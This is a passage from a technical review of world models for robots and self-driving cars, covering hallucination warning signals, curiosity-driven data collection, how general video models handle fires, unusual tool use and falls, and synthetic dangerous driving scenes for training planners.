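Hansen and Wang compute three warning signals from the model alone, without the true future. The simplest is a round trip. The decoder turns a predicted latent state ẑ into a picture, the encoder turns the picture back into a latent state, and the signal is the distance between the two. In outline, with D for the decoder and E for the encoder,

r = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖

If a latent state resembles those common in training, decoding it and encoding the result should return almost the same state, because the encoder and decoder were trained on many similar examples. Unfamiliar states tend to change in the process.

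Another signal measures how unsteady the path is from noise to the finished latent state. The last signal measures how much the results vary when the program generates the same future several times from different random noise. It resembles the ensemble disagreement in robot safety filters but needs only one network, and it includes variation due to chance, which the ensemble formula subtracts.

Scenes with a lot of movement produce larger signals even when the model knows them well, so Hansen and Wang correct for motion, roughly by dividing each signal by m, the amount by which the latent states change. A fast scene with a round-trip error of 0.3 and a motion of 0.6 has a corrected signal of 0.5. A quiet scene with an error of 0.2 and a motion of 0.1 has a corrected signal of 2, so the warning goes to the quiet scene.

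On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the gain over the frozen picture. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect ranking, with the highest warning on the worst rollout. The next table shows how well the signals and some simpler measures detect the two failures that concern the dynamics, using AUC values aggregated by task, where 0.5 is guessing.

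| Measure | Actions ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error, corrected for motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Unsteady denoising, corrected for motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between random starts, corrected for motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Unsteady denoising, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
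| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Motion alone detects divergent rollouts about as well as the warning signals do, probably in part because of how the gain and the signals are calculated. In a scene that hardly moves, a frozen picture is an almost perfect prediction, so a model that adds a little blur gets a negative gain. Dividing a signal by motion also raises it in those scenes, so the signal and the gain would be correlated even if the signal carried no other information. The signals have better support on ignored actions, where all three clearly outperform motion.

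The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the coverage explanation. Distance to the nearest training examples is the table's most literal measure of coverage and the number of training frames is its crudest, yet both did worse than the signals that depend on the model's own behaviour. Hansen and Wang could reasonably reply that a thousand frames of the same movement cover very little and that distances between latent states are a poor guide to similarity. But in that case the table mainly shows that the model's behaviour can be used to predict where it will go wrong, which is useful whatever the cause.

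An outside test, RSI-Bench's *Label-Free Hallucination Prediction for a Pretrained World Model*, gave a lower figure. It ran the released model on 300 sequences from 12 tasks and got a rank correlation of 0.571 for variation between two random starts. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the test used so few starts and the benchmark page has no named author. Warning programs written by AI agents reached up to 0.858. The best one relied heavily on replay, in which the model predicts frames that the robot has already seen and the program checks the result. Cao and Bansal's safety filter likewise compares predictions with what the camera then shows.

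### False futures that look normal

When a van is approaching a pedestrian, the dangerous hallucination is a clear picture of an empty road. The encoder and decoder should reconstruct this picture well because they have processed millions like it.

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in simulated mazes. By step 17 of one rollout, the imagined agent had drifted to a part of the maze that the real agent never visited, but the picture still looked like a normal maze. They trained a network on real transitions to estimate how much a predicted state would have to change, and in what direction, to become a plausible successor of the current one. Using large changes as a sign of hallucination, they detected hallucinations with an AUC of up to 0.80. But part of the error moved the prediction from one plausible state to another, which a plausibility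 check cannot detect.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) opened a sealed door in a maze after training, revealing a room with the same walls as the rest but a new layout. They tested warning signals on four world models. On the three that could reconstruct images, reconstruction error had an AUC between 0.05 and 0.09, which means the error was nearly always lower in the new room than in the old ones, as if the new room were more familiar. In another test, a simulated figure fell twenty times, and the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out they were) did not trigger an alarm for any of the falls.

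Their own signal raised an alarm before all twenty. It measures how much evidence supports a prediction, separately from how definite the prediction is:

doubt = W / (W + S)

Here S is the evidence the network has accumulated for this combination of scene and action, and W is a constant. If W = 2, the doubt is 0.01 when S = 198 and 0.5 when S = 2. Training removes evidence that no recorded transition supports, so a familiar scene paired with an untried action should get a high doubt. This suits rare dangers, where the scene is often ordinary and only the action is unusual. However, the method needs latent states made of discrete categories, which the MMBench2 model doesn't have. It also raised an alarm in a room where only the paint had changed.

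### Sampling evenly across tasks

One of the two remedies that Hansen and Wang propose uses no new data. A training program normally picks frames at random from the whole dataset, so tasks with long episodes dominate. For the same number of episodes, a game with 1,000 steps per episode supplies 40 times as many frames as a robot task with 25. Coverage-aware sampling instead picks a task at random, with equal chances, and then picks frames from that task. Hansen and Wang trained the encoder and decoder this way for another 30,000 steps, and then the dynamics for another 30,000.

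Averaged over the 200 training tasks, the rollout gain rose by 0.88 decibels, which means about 18 per cent less squared error. Reconstruction improved by 0.44 decibels and the action ratio by 0.29. Reconstruction did not improve when the encoder and decoder trained for the same 30,000 steps with the old sampling, so extra training alone does not explain its improvement.

Sampling evenly didn't improve the rollouts on the ten unseen tasks. The gain over a frozen picture was −12.4 decibels before and −12.5 after, so the model's error was nearly 18 times the frozen picture's. Reweighting can make better use of rare examples, but it can't help when the data contains none.

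### Looking for the worst predictions

The other remedy collects new data where the model is likely to fail. It uses the world model as a planner, with the round-trip signal in place of a goal:

1. From the current state, the program proposes 32 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and the model imagines the outcome of each.
2. It scores each imagined trajectory by the corrected round-trip signal, so a high score means a high expected hallucination.
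3. It proposes new sequences similar to the highest-scoring ones and repeats this for three rounds.
4. It executes the winning sequence in the real environment, which here is the simulator, and records what happens.
5. After 50 trajectories per task, Hansen and Wang train the encoder, decoder and dynamics further on the recordings.

This is curiosity-driven data collection. Earlier work mostly used it to teach an agent one task, but Hansen and Wang used it to improve a world model. They tested it on the ten unseen tasks and on ten familiar ones, and for comparison they collected 50 trajectories per task in several other ways. The table shows the results for the unseen tasks. The task score measures how well a planner performs when it uses the model to play, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions score 0.118.

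| Recordings added | Rollout gain (dB) | Action ratio | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert program | +2.8 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| People playing | +3.9 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Adding fifty random-action trajectories turned useless rollouts into good ones, mostly by improving the encoder and decoder. The original model reconstructed frames from the unseen tasks at 17 decibels, compared with 38 for familiar tasks, which is more than a hundred times the squared error. When Hansen and Wang added the new data but retrained only the dynamics, the gain stayed at −11.3 decibels. Off-the-shelf encoders and decoders trained on far larger collections of images and video reconstructed the unseen tasks well. One of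 them, Wan 2.1, reached 36.6 decibels without further training. General footage can therefore provide much of the visual training a model needs, but it doesn't show what an action does in a particular game.

Curiosity's advantage over random actions is much less certain. Its rollout gain was only a third of a decibel higher, and the ranking depended on the test recordings, half of which came from the expert program and half from people. On the expert recordings, curiosity data improved rollouts by 2.7 decibels, as much as expert data and more than human data (2.2). On the human recordings, it improved them by 3.4, slightly less than random actions (3.6) and far less than human data (5.6). On the ten familiar tasks, runs in which the program did nothing improved rollouts as much as any other kind.

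The advantage of curiosity is clearer in the task scores, where it reached about 90 per cent of the score for expert or human data (0.325 against 0.362). These scores come from only three episodes per task, so the gap between them may not be real. The planner also starts its search from a network trained to imitate the recorded actions, which may explain part of the expert data's lead. Data from random or idle runs greatly improved the predictions but lowered the task score below that of the model with no new data, so better average prediction does not guarantee better decisions.

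Other experiments suggest that the choice of curiosity signal matters a lot. Bateman and colleagues started with 3,000 expert runs of a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and added 500 runs from one exploration method at a time. They measured the share of the gripper's pixels and the share of the block's pixels that a model placed correctly, and scored it on the lower share at each step. Two standard exploration methods lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.19. Their own method raised it to 0.34, above the 0.22 of a model trained on 300,000 expert runs. Their method starts near the expert's behaviour and rewards actions whose effects can be told apart, in situations that the data cover thinly. They suspect that wider exploration produces isolated "islands" of data that a model cannot connect to the rest.

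They did not test Hansen and Wang's signal. Most of their improvement was in predicting the gripper, which the robot controls directly. Predictions of the block improved less, and safety usually depends on what happens to the objects and people the robot touches.

Another weakness is that the search runs inside the faulty model. Berger and colleagues found that drifting rollouts in an older Dreamer design also predicted more reward than the simulator gave. If the MMBench2 model drifts in the same way, a search over 32 imagined steps would miss trajectories that look normal only because the model has returned to states familiar from training.

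### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

All of these methods favor whatever the model has seen too little of, and most unfamiliar things are harmless. A kitchen robot that follows the round-trip signal might use its 50 trajectories on a patterned tablecloth, because the score doesn't account for heat, force or people. Adding a term for harm would require the model to predict harm in unfamiliar situations, which it can't do.

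The round-trip signal can also miss a danger, because it gives no warning when the model correctly predicts an accident. *HaWMPO* (2026), which trains robots inside generated video, compares generated clips with recordings of both successful and failed attempts, and states that "Task failure alone does not imply hallucination." A model that correctly shows a glass falling off a table is working well, and a separate failure classifier has to recognise the fall as bad. The round-trip signal cannot replace that classifier, because a low value doesn't mean that an action is safe.

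Balancing training data across tasks also does little to make hazards more common. Suppose a cooking task supplies 0.1 per cent of all training frames, and one in 10,000 of its clips shows a fire. Sampling evenly across 200 tasks raises the cooking task's share to 0.5 per cent, so fires go from one clip in ten million to one in two million, but they are as rare as before within the cooking task. To sample evenly across outcomes, somebody has to know which clips show the hazard, which is why Nexar searched its recorded drives and paid annotators to check the results.

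MMBench2 scores could also improve without a model getting better at predicting hazards, because rollout gain, like the usual training loss, is an average that a small flame hardly affects. Hansen and Wang did not set out to measure rare dangerous states, and they say it is unknown whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

Curiosity-driven exploration is harmless in MMBench2 because a simulated robot can fall over any number of times. On real hardware, step 4 of the procedure would have the robot carry out the action whose outcome it predicts least accurately. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports a similar procedure. It trains policies that exploit errors in the world model to get unrealistically high rewards, runs them on a real robot, and retrains the model on the results. It repeats this seven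 times on a humanoid robot called the G1. The method finds the overly optimistic predictions that make a world model dangerous, and it is a sensible way to correct a model of pushing a cube. But a policy that scores well because the model has missed a hazard is especially unsafe to test near a person.

Robots that collect data unattended therefore need limits. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a robot arm played with objects for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, while a safety filter kept it within a conservative workspace. As with the latent safety filters, the recordings then lack whatever happens outside the limits. Relaxing the filter produces more informative data but also more accidents. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that collecting enough unsafe situations may require endangering people and robots, and calls the safety implications of this trade-off largely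 underexplored. As one alternative, it suggests using images, text and videos of people from the web, which already include accidents.

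## Fires, floods and unusual physics in models trained on general video

Web video includes many fires, floods, tornadoes and falls that a single fleet or robot may never record. When the robotaxi company Waymo announced a world model in February 2026, its driverless cars had covered nearly 200 million miles. Human drivers would have about two fatal events over that distance, at the rate Liu and Feng estimate, and Waymo's cars probably encountered no tornadoes. A model trained on general video could supply these missing events if it has learned how they develop as well as what they look like.

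### The Waymo World Model

Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic, interactive environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry are trained from scratch on a company's own road recordings, which limits them to situations its cars have encountered. The clips in Waymo's announcement show events far outside that range, including a tornado, the car driving out of a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a reckless driver leaving the road, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

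Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, but Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar readings alongside camera images. Waymo gives no details of this training, but it presumably used paired camera and lidar recordings from its own cars, because web video contains no lidar. If so, the model had few or no real examples of lidar readings in a fire or a flood. Smoke scatters laser pulses and standing water can reflect them away from the sensor, so the generated lidar for these scenes may be much less accurate than the images.

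Engineers can steer the simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to check whether it could safely have gone ahead in a recorded situation where it gave way. They can rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use words to request a change, such as snow or nightfall, or an entirely invented scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam clip into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage.

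Changing how the car drives is probably the hardest of these to get right in dangerous situations, since driving models trained on careful driving tend to show a safe ending whatever the car does. Waymo says its model responds to driving inputs but gives no figures for how accurately. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. There is therefore no published collision recall or false collision rate for the model, and no comparison of a simulated flood with a real one.

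The fire and flood scenes came from written requests. This is useful for testing a driving program because engineers can add a hazard whenever they want, without needing the model to predict it. But the simulation must also get the hazard's effects right. If simulated floodwater never slows or lifts a car, a driving program that drives through it will pass the test. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade-press column, reports that in May and June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid flooded roads and 3,871 because some could enter closed construction zones. The column warns against simply blaming the world model.

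### Hammering a nail with a book

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation*, tested how general image and video models cope with events that are rare in their training data. Their benchmark, Tailor-Bench, contains no disasters. It has 80 everyday tasks that require a tool, and each task comes in three kinds of scenario:

- **Regular:** a person uses the normal tool, such as a hammer for a nail.
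- **Unconventional:** a person uses an odd tool that would work, such as a heavy book for the nail or a coin for a screw.
- **Impossible:** a person uses a tool that cannot work, such as a sponge to cut a carrot. A correct image or video shows the attempt failing.

Each task has one regular, two unconventional and two impossible tools, giving 400 combinations of task and tool. For each combination, Li and colleagues wrote predictive prompts to ask what will happen and descriptive prompts to specify the outcome that the model should show. Each type has an image and a video version, which makes 1,600 prompts.

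The main score, interaction accuracy, is the share of checklist questions about the interaction and its result, such as whether the nail went in, that an image or video passes. A second checklist, instruction adherence, covers whether the right objects are present and have the right properties. Raters also scored physical realism and visual quality from 0 to 5. Nine people scored a sample of the outputs, with at least three people per output, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them too.

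Li and colleagues tested four image models (Z-Image, Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-1 and Nano-Banana-2) and four video models (HunyuanVideo-1.5, Wan 2.2, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1). The table shows the human scores for interaction accuracy, averaged over the four models of each type.

| Models and prompts | Regular | Unconventional | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, predictive | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Image, descriptive | 70% | 50% | 45% |
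| Video, predictive | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| Video, descriptive | 66% | 39% | 36% |

Most of the drop is between regular and unconventional tools. If a model had learned that driving a nail takes a hard, heavy object, it should do almost as well with a book as with a hammer. The models seem instead to have learned which objects usually appear together.

Image models mostly got the end state wrong. When given an impossible tool, they often ignored the constraint and showed, for example, a sponge slicing a carrot. Video models also made errors in how events unfolded. In Li and colleagues' examples, a hammer touches a nail without a swing, a book is rigid at first and then bends like a soft object, and a walnut cracks before anything presses on it. They add that small errors in early frames tend to grow.

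The impossible tools are the closest to a safety problem, because a model that shows them working is too optimistic, like a driving model that makes a crash disappear. A household robot that planned with such a model might predict that it could safely lift a hot pan with a paper napkin.

Specifying the outcome hardly helped the video models. This suggests that they not only failed to predict the result but also could not generate an unusual interaction on request. Requests for fires and floods may work better, because people film and share those far more often than they film somebody hammering with a book. But general video probably contains little footage of dangers that people rarely think to film, such as a pan slowly overheating.

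Li and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is physical reasoning, not visual quality, but their scores support this less clearly than they suggest. In the human ratings of video models with predictive prompts, visual quality fell by about 0.9 points out of 5 from the regular to the impossible tools, about as much as physical realism (0.8). Instruction adherence fell by 32 percentage points, more than interaction accuracy (28). If the sponge is missing or looks like a knife, the clip is weak evidence of whether the model has learned what a sponge can do. The benchmark therefore shows that the models handle unusual scenes badly, but not how much of that comes from weak physical reasoning.

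The comparison is also fairly small. If the 1,080 outputs were spread evenly, each model produced about 22 for each combination of scenario and prompt type, so differences of a few points mean little. Some models refused certain prompts, probably because of safety filters, and Li and colleagues replaced those prompts. Such filters could be a greater obstacle to generating realistic injuries.

### When a small difference decides the outcome

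Whether a scene is dangerous often depends on a small detail. For example, a uniform box stays on a table if slightly less than half of it hangs over the edge and falls if slightly more than half does, though the two scenes look nearly the same. *The Flip Test* (2026) tested 11 video models on 300 pairs of such scenes, half of them simulated and half real. Two language models judged from each generated video whether the object fell.

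Scoring by pairs matters because a model that always predicts that the box stays put gets half of the scenes right but none of the pairs. The video models seldom changed their prediction within a pair, and *The Flip Test* identifies this insensitivity to the boundary as their main failure. A latent-only model in the maze experiments, whose latent state had lost the block, had a similar fault. *The Flip Test* doesn't show whether the video models lost the exact position of the box in the encoder or kept it and predicted the wrong motion.

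A model can also fail by never starting the event. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) tested six models, including Veo 3.1 and Runway Gen-4.5, on videos that stop just before a consequence. The paper argues that the usual checks, which compare a video with the recorded future or look for broken physical laws, can miss this failure. For example, a clip in which a leaning shelf keeps leaning may break no obvious law.

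In the same paper, people also predicted what would happen from the same starting points. The recorded outcome got the most support overall, but people sometimes split between several plausible outcomes. A single recording is therefore an imperfect standard, particularly for dangers that are still some seconds away.

### Forecasting where a fire will spread

The most direct test of a general video model on a disaster used wildfires. For *PhysFire-WM*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) flew drones with infrared cameras over fires in five regions and recorded 226 clips. Each model received 17 frames, taken five seconds apart, and had to predict the next 17, which cover about a minute and a half.

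They scored the predicted outline of the fire by its overlap with the real one, which is the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. If the outlines each cover 100 squares of a map and share 80 of them, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. They trained on most of the clips from three regions and tested on the rest, as well as on clips from two new regions.

| Model | Overlap, familiar regions | Overlap, new regions |
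|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-VACE (general video model) | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| CogVideoX (general video model) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| WRF-SFIRE (physics simulator) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| PhysFire-WM | 0.86 | 0.81 |

In the new regions, both general video models did slightly worse than a conventional simulator that uses equations for heat and wind. The simulator did equally well in familiar and new regions, whereas CogVideoX's score fell by 0.11 in the new ones. Wan2.1 tended to predict rectangular fires and underestimate the heat.

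Image quality was a misleading guide to accuracy. In the new regions, CogVideoX's frames were closer to the real ones than PhysFire-WM's on LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity where lower is better (0.12 against 0.15), but its fire outlines were clearly less accurate (0.70 against 0.81).

PhysFire-WM is itself a general video model, Wan2.1, with two additions. The first is a forecast from a small physics simulator, which solves an equation for how the fire changes over time:

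c ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) − (v + γ∇z)·∇T + S(T)

T marks where the fire is burning, and c is heat capacity. The first term on the right represents the fire spreading to neighbouring ground at a rate set by k. The second represents the fire moving with the wind v and the slope of the terrain z, with γ setting the strength of the slope's effect. S(T) is the heat that burning adds minus the heat lost to cooling. Zhou and colleagues estimate S(T) from the earlier frames and feed the resulting outlines to the video model. The second addition is joint training, in which one network learns to predict both the infrared video and the fire's outline.

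Joint training seems to have helped more than the simulator's physics. In tests within a single region, the simulator's forecast raised the overlap from 0.81 to 0.83, and joint training raised it further to 0.89. The physics may matter more in new regions, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the test there.

The comparison with the general models has two weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether they first trained those models on fire footage. They probably did, at least for Wan2.1, because its image scores within a single region are identical to those of PhysFire-WM trained without the simulator. A general model without that training would presumably do worse. The comparison also omits the simplest forecast, that the fire's outline stays where it is. A slow fire may hardly move in a minute and a half, so that forecast might achieve an overlap of 0.7 or higher.

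The drone clips also show fires from above, with no people in the scene. A kitchen robot has to predict whether a burning pan will set fire to the curtain, and the clips show nothing like that.

In *FireWorldBench*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) study fires in buildings, but they test multimodal language models, which take in text and images and answer in words. They simulated 494 fires with software that fire engineers use, reconstructed 26 more from real experiments, and wrote 9,074 questions. In one question, soot reaches the ceiling within a few seconds, and the model must say what will happen next if conditions stay the same.

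On the simulated fires, the best average accuracy was 55.3 per cent when the models received written sensor records and 44.8 per cent when they received images of the temperature, smoke and other quantities. The best model with sensor records, GPT-5.6-Luna, was 66.6 per cent accurate at forecasting how a fire would develop but only 48.1 per cent accurate at predicting the effects of interventions such as changing the ventilation, which is the ability a planner depends on. The test included small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the strongest current models may do better.

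Training four small models on fire questions raised their accuracy by 7 to 12 points but made their confidence less reliable. All four got worse Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a model's confidence and whether its answer was right. A robot using such a model would be right more often but would have less warning of its errors.

### Falls and injuries

No one seems to have directly measured how accurately general video models predict injuries to people. Several projects generate scenes of such injuries, but use them to test or train other systems.

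In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one program to edit a hazard, such as a knife near a hand or a full sink under a running tap, into the first frame of real robot-arm recordings. The video generator Wan2.7 then produced the rest of each clip. They made 7,200 such clips of direct attacks on people, fires, electrical hazards, leaking water and falling objects. Reviewers discarded clips with implausible motion, so the near-perfect quality scores of the remaining clips don't show how often Wan2.7 predicted a hazard correctly. The share of clips rejected would be a better guide.

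Yin and colleagues then trained a robot control model to keep still in the hazardous scenes, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent. However, the safe half of the training set was real recordings and the hazardous half was generated, so the model may have learned to stop whenever an image looks edited. The test may not have caught this, because its scenes came from the same generator. It also counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that pulled a knife away from someone's hand would have failed.

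*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) used Veo 3 to make clips of five to ten seconds, based on American injury records, in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. It used the clips to test whether other models recognise the risk, and kept only those where human raters largely agreed on when somebody should step in. *OmniFall* (2025) used Wan 2.2 to generate 12,000 clips of falls and everyday actions, about 17 hours in total, as material for fall detectors. The prompts specified the cause and direction of each fall, so the generator did not have to predict that a fall would happen.

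Recognising a fall is easier than predicting one, but general models still miss many. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), six people staged falls in front of a low-resolution thermal camera. The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 279 of 414 falls (67 per cent) and raised no false alarms in 499 clips of other activities. It described 87 of the 135 missed falls as deliberate, controlled movements. It did worst on slow falls from a crouch and on falls from a chair, which can look like sitting down.

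Video also doesn't show much of what makes an accident harmful. FireWorldBench simulates carbon monoxide because the gas is part of what makes a fire deadly, but a camera cannot record it. A person walking out of a smoky room may look the same whether or not they have inhaled a dangerous amount. Even an accurate video forecast would need a separate estimate of harm, based on medical or engineering knowledge.

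A direct test would be easy to design, at least for falls. Researchers could give a video model the last second before each of a set of staged falls, along with similar moments before a person merely sat down, and count how often the generated person falls in each case. This would measure recall and false alarms, as the dashcam experiments did for crashes. Because the falls would be staged, nobody would have to be hurt to make the recordings.

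## Synthetic dangerous scenes for training driving systems

Several groups propose creating the dangerous scenes that recordings of careful driving lack. They alter recorded traffic until a collision threatens, then train a driving system on the result. Most of this work trains a planner, a network that turns camera images into a path for the car, rather than a world model. A planner has to learn which path avoids a collision, but it doesn't have to generate images of one.

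### From a recorded scene to a dangerous one

*World Engine* (2026) describes a method with four steps:

1. **Find the failures.** The team trained a planner to imitate human drivers on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of city driving. It then ran the planner on the same scenes in a simple simulator, where other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In 5,340 scenes the planner hit something or left the road.
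2. **Rebuild the scene.** A program represents each of these scenes as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded camera images. This technique is known as 3D Gaussian splatting. Each road user has its own blobs, so engineers can move a car and render the view from a place where the camera never was.
3. **Vary the traffic.** A diffusion model generates new paths for the surrounding vehicles. One method shifts the end points of recorded paths by up to a metre. Another picks one of the nearest vehicles and sends it to within a metre or two of the planner's own destination, which produces an aggressive cut-in.
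4. **Train by reinforcement.** The planner drives through the altered scenes, and training favours the choices that earn a high reward.

The last step supplies what recordings lack, because the planner carries out its own bad decisions and the simulator computes their results. The reward has the same form as the scoring rule described earlier for world models:

reward = G × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

The gate G is 0 if the car hits a moving road user or leaves the road. T is 1 if the car always stays more than a second away from a predicted collision, and 0 otherwise. P and C again measure progress and comfort. A car that stops and never moves again (T = 1, P = 0, C = 1) gets a reward of 0.58, the same as a car that speeds smoothly through a near miss (T = 0, P = 1, C = 1). A car that passes safely at full progress gets 1. According to the team, giving T and P equal weight helped prevent both kinds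 of bad driving.

Training also penalizes the planner more the further its choices move from those of the original planner, and mixes in real recordings. Both measures are meant to preserve ordinary driving.

The scenes in step 1 are less rare than the paper's wording suggests. The planner failed in about a tenth of the scenes it had trained on, whereas the assumed rate in earlier examples was one collision in 10,000 clips. The danger came mostly from the planner's response, since a human driver had presumably got through the same scenes safely.

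### What the extra training achieved

The team tested the planner on 288 difficult scenes from recordings not used in training. The planner drove each scene for four seconds in the simulator. A scene counted as a success if the car neither crashed nor left the road. The overall score combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Extra training data | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
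| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated driving, traffic not varied | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Simulated driving, traffic varied | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut the failure rate from 26.3 to 11.1 per cent. The choice of test scenes doesn't explain this gain. The team chose scenes where a baseline planner tends to fail, so almost any change to the planner might have helped a little, but extra training on ordinary recordings lowered the success rate.

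Some of the added safety came from more cautious driving. Varying the traffic raised the success rate from 78.0 to 88.9 per cent but lowered progress by nine points, so the overall score rose by only 2.8 points. The planner trained on synthetic replays was almost as safe as the best one, apparently because it drove cautiously.

A planner trained on half of the recordings and then on the generated scenes also beat one trained on all 103,288 recorded scenes. The paper's larger claim, that the method is worth about ten times as much recorded data, relies on extrapolating a curve well beyond the amounts the team tested.

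The team then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had already trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent over 643 scenarios. In 1,206 other difficult scenarios, collisions at intersections fell by 24.1 per cent and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 per cent. Performance in ordinary scenarios also improved. These are relative changes, so a drop from 11 collisions to 6 would count the same as a drop from 110 to 60. The smaller reduction for pedestrians and cyclists fits the team's warning that its traffic model represents them less well than cars.

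On the road in Shanghai, the improved planner covered about 200 kilometres without a human taking over, while the original needed one intervention. This is weak evidence, because a planner that needed help once every 200 kilometres on average would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without help.

### A crash test in rendered video

World Engine's main benchmark uses the same simulator for training and testing, so the planner could have learned behaviour that works only in that simulator. A separate test would be more convincing. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) provides one modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

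They took 14 nuScenes recordings and inserted a car that stands in the lane, approaches head-on in the wrong lane, or crosses from the side. If the planner doesn't react, a collision follows after about four seconds. A neural renderer produces the camera images, the planner's decision moves the car, and the renderer then produces new images from the new position. The test is therefore closed-loop, meaning that the planner has to live with its earlier decisions. An open-loop test only compares its plans with what a human driver did. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

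4 × (1 − v / v₀)

where v is the impact speed and v₀ the impact speed without any reaction. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

In their published settings, two leading planners of the time, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 68.7 and 92.5 per cent of runs. Ljungbergh and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that used the planners' own detections and braked whenever a detected object was in front of the car and less than two seconds away. With this rule, the car hit stationary vehicles in only 6 to 10 per cent of runs, compared with 96 per cent for VAD, which had evidently detected the obstacles without acting on them. The car still crashed in every frontal and side run under the rule, although at lower speed, so braking late for whatever is directly ahead is not enough in general.

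### Scenes aimed at one planner

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used this test on two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. For each planner, they generated 50 training scenes that targeted its weaknesses.

Finding a weakness means trying many attacks and observing how the planner responds. The planner needs camera images, and rendering one scene for six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. With about 60 attempts for each of 50 scenes, the search would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

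They avoided this cost by building a cheap stand-in for the planner. A planner of this type has a perception part, which turns images into a list of features, and a planning head, which turns the features into a path. Seyam and colleagues copied the planning head and left it unchanged. In front of it they put a small network, the adapter A, which computes the features directly from an overhead map b of where everything is:

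stand-in path = head(A(b))

The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86 million for the whole of SparseDrive and 92 million for DiffusionDrive. It learned from ordinary recordings to reproduce both the features and the final path of the real planner. The search then works as follows:

1. The program takes a recorded scene and gives one vehicle a series of accelerations and steering angles. A simple model of a car's motion turns these into a path.
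2. It adjusts the series by gradient descent so that the attacker reaches the planner's predicted path at the same moment as the planner's car. Further terms keep the attacker on the road, away from other vehicles and within realistic limits of steering and acceleration. The stand-in plans again as the attacker moves.
3. It sorts the attacks into 25 groups by timing and angle of approach and keeps the closest one in each group, so that the search doesn't find the same attack again and again. One attack per recorded scene goes forward.
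4. With the attacker's path fixed, a geometric solver looks for an escape that stays at least four metres clear after a one-second reaction delay. It found none for 15 per cent of the attacks, and the program discarded those.
5. A video generator called MagicDriveV2 renders the scene with the car taking the escape, and the real planner learns to choose that path.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering another 70. Seyam and colleagues changed only the planning head in training, and the new scenes made up 13.6 per cent of the examples, with ordinary scenes making up the rest. They also trained each planner on 50 scenes from each of three simpler methods, and on the scenes aimed at the other planner.

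| Training scenes added | SparseDrive, collisions | DiffusionDrive, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Planner's car strays and recovers, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacker that passes close to the recorded path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

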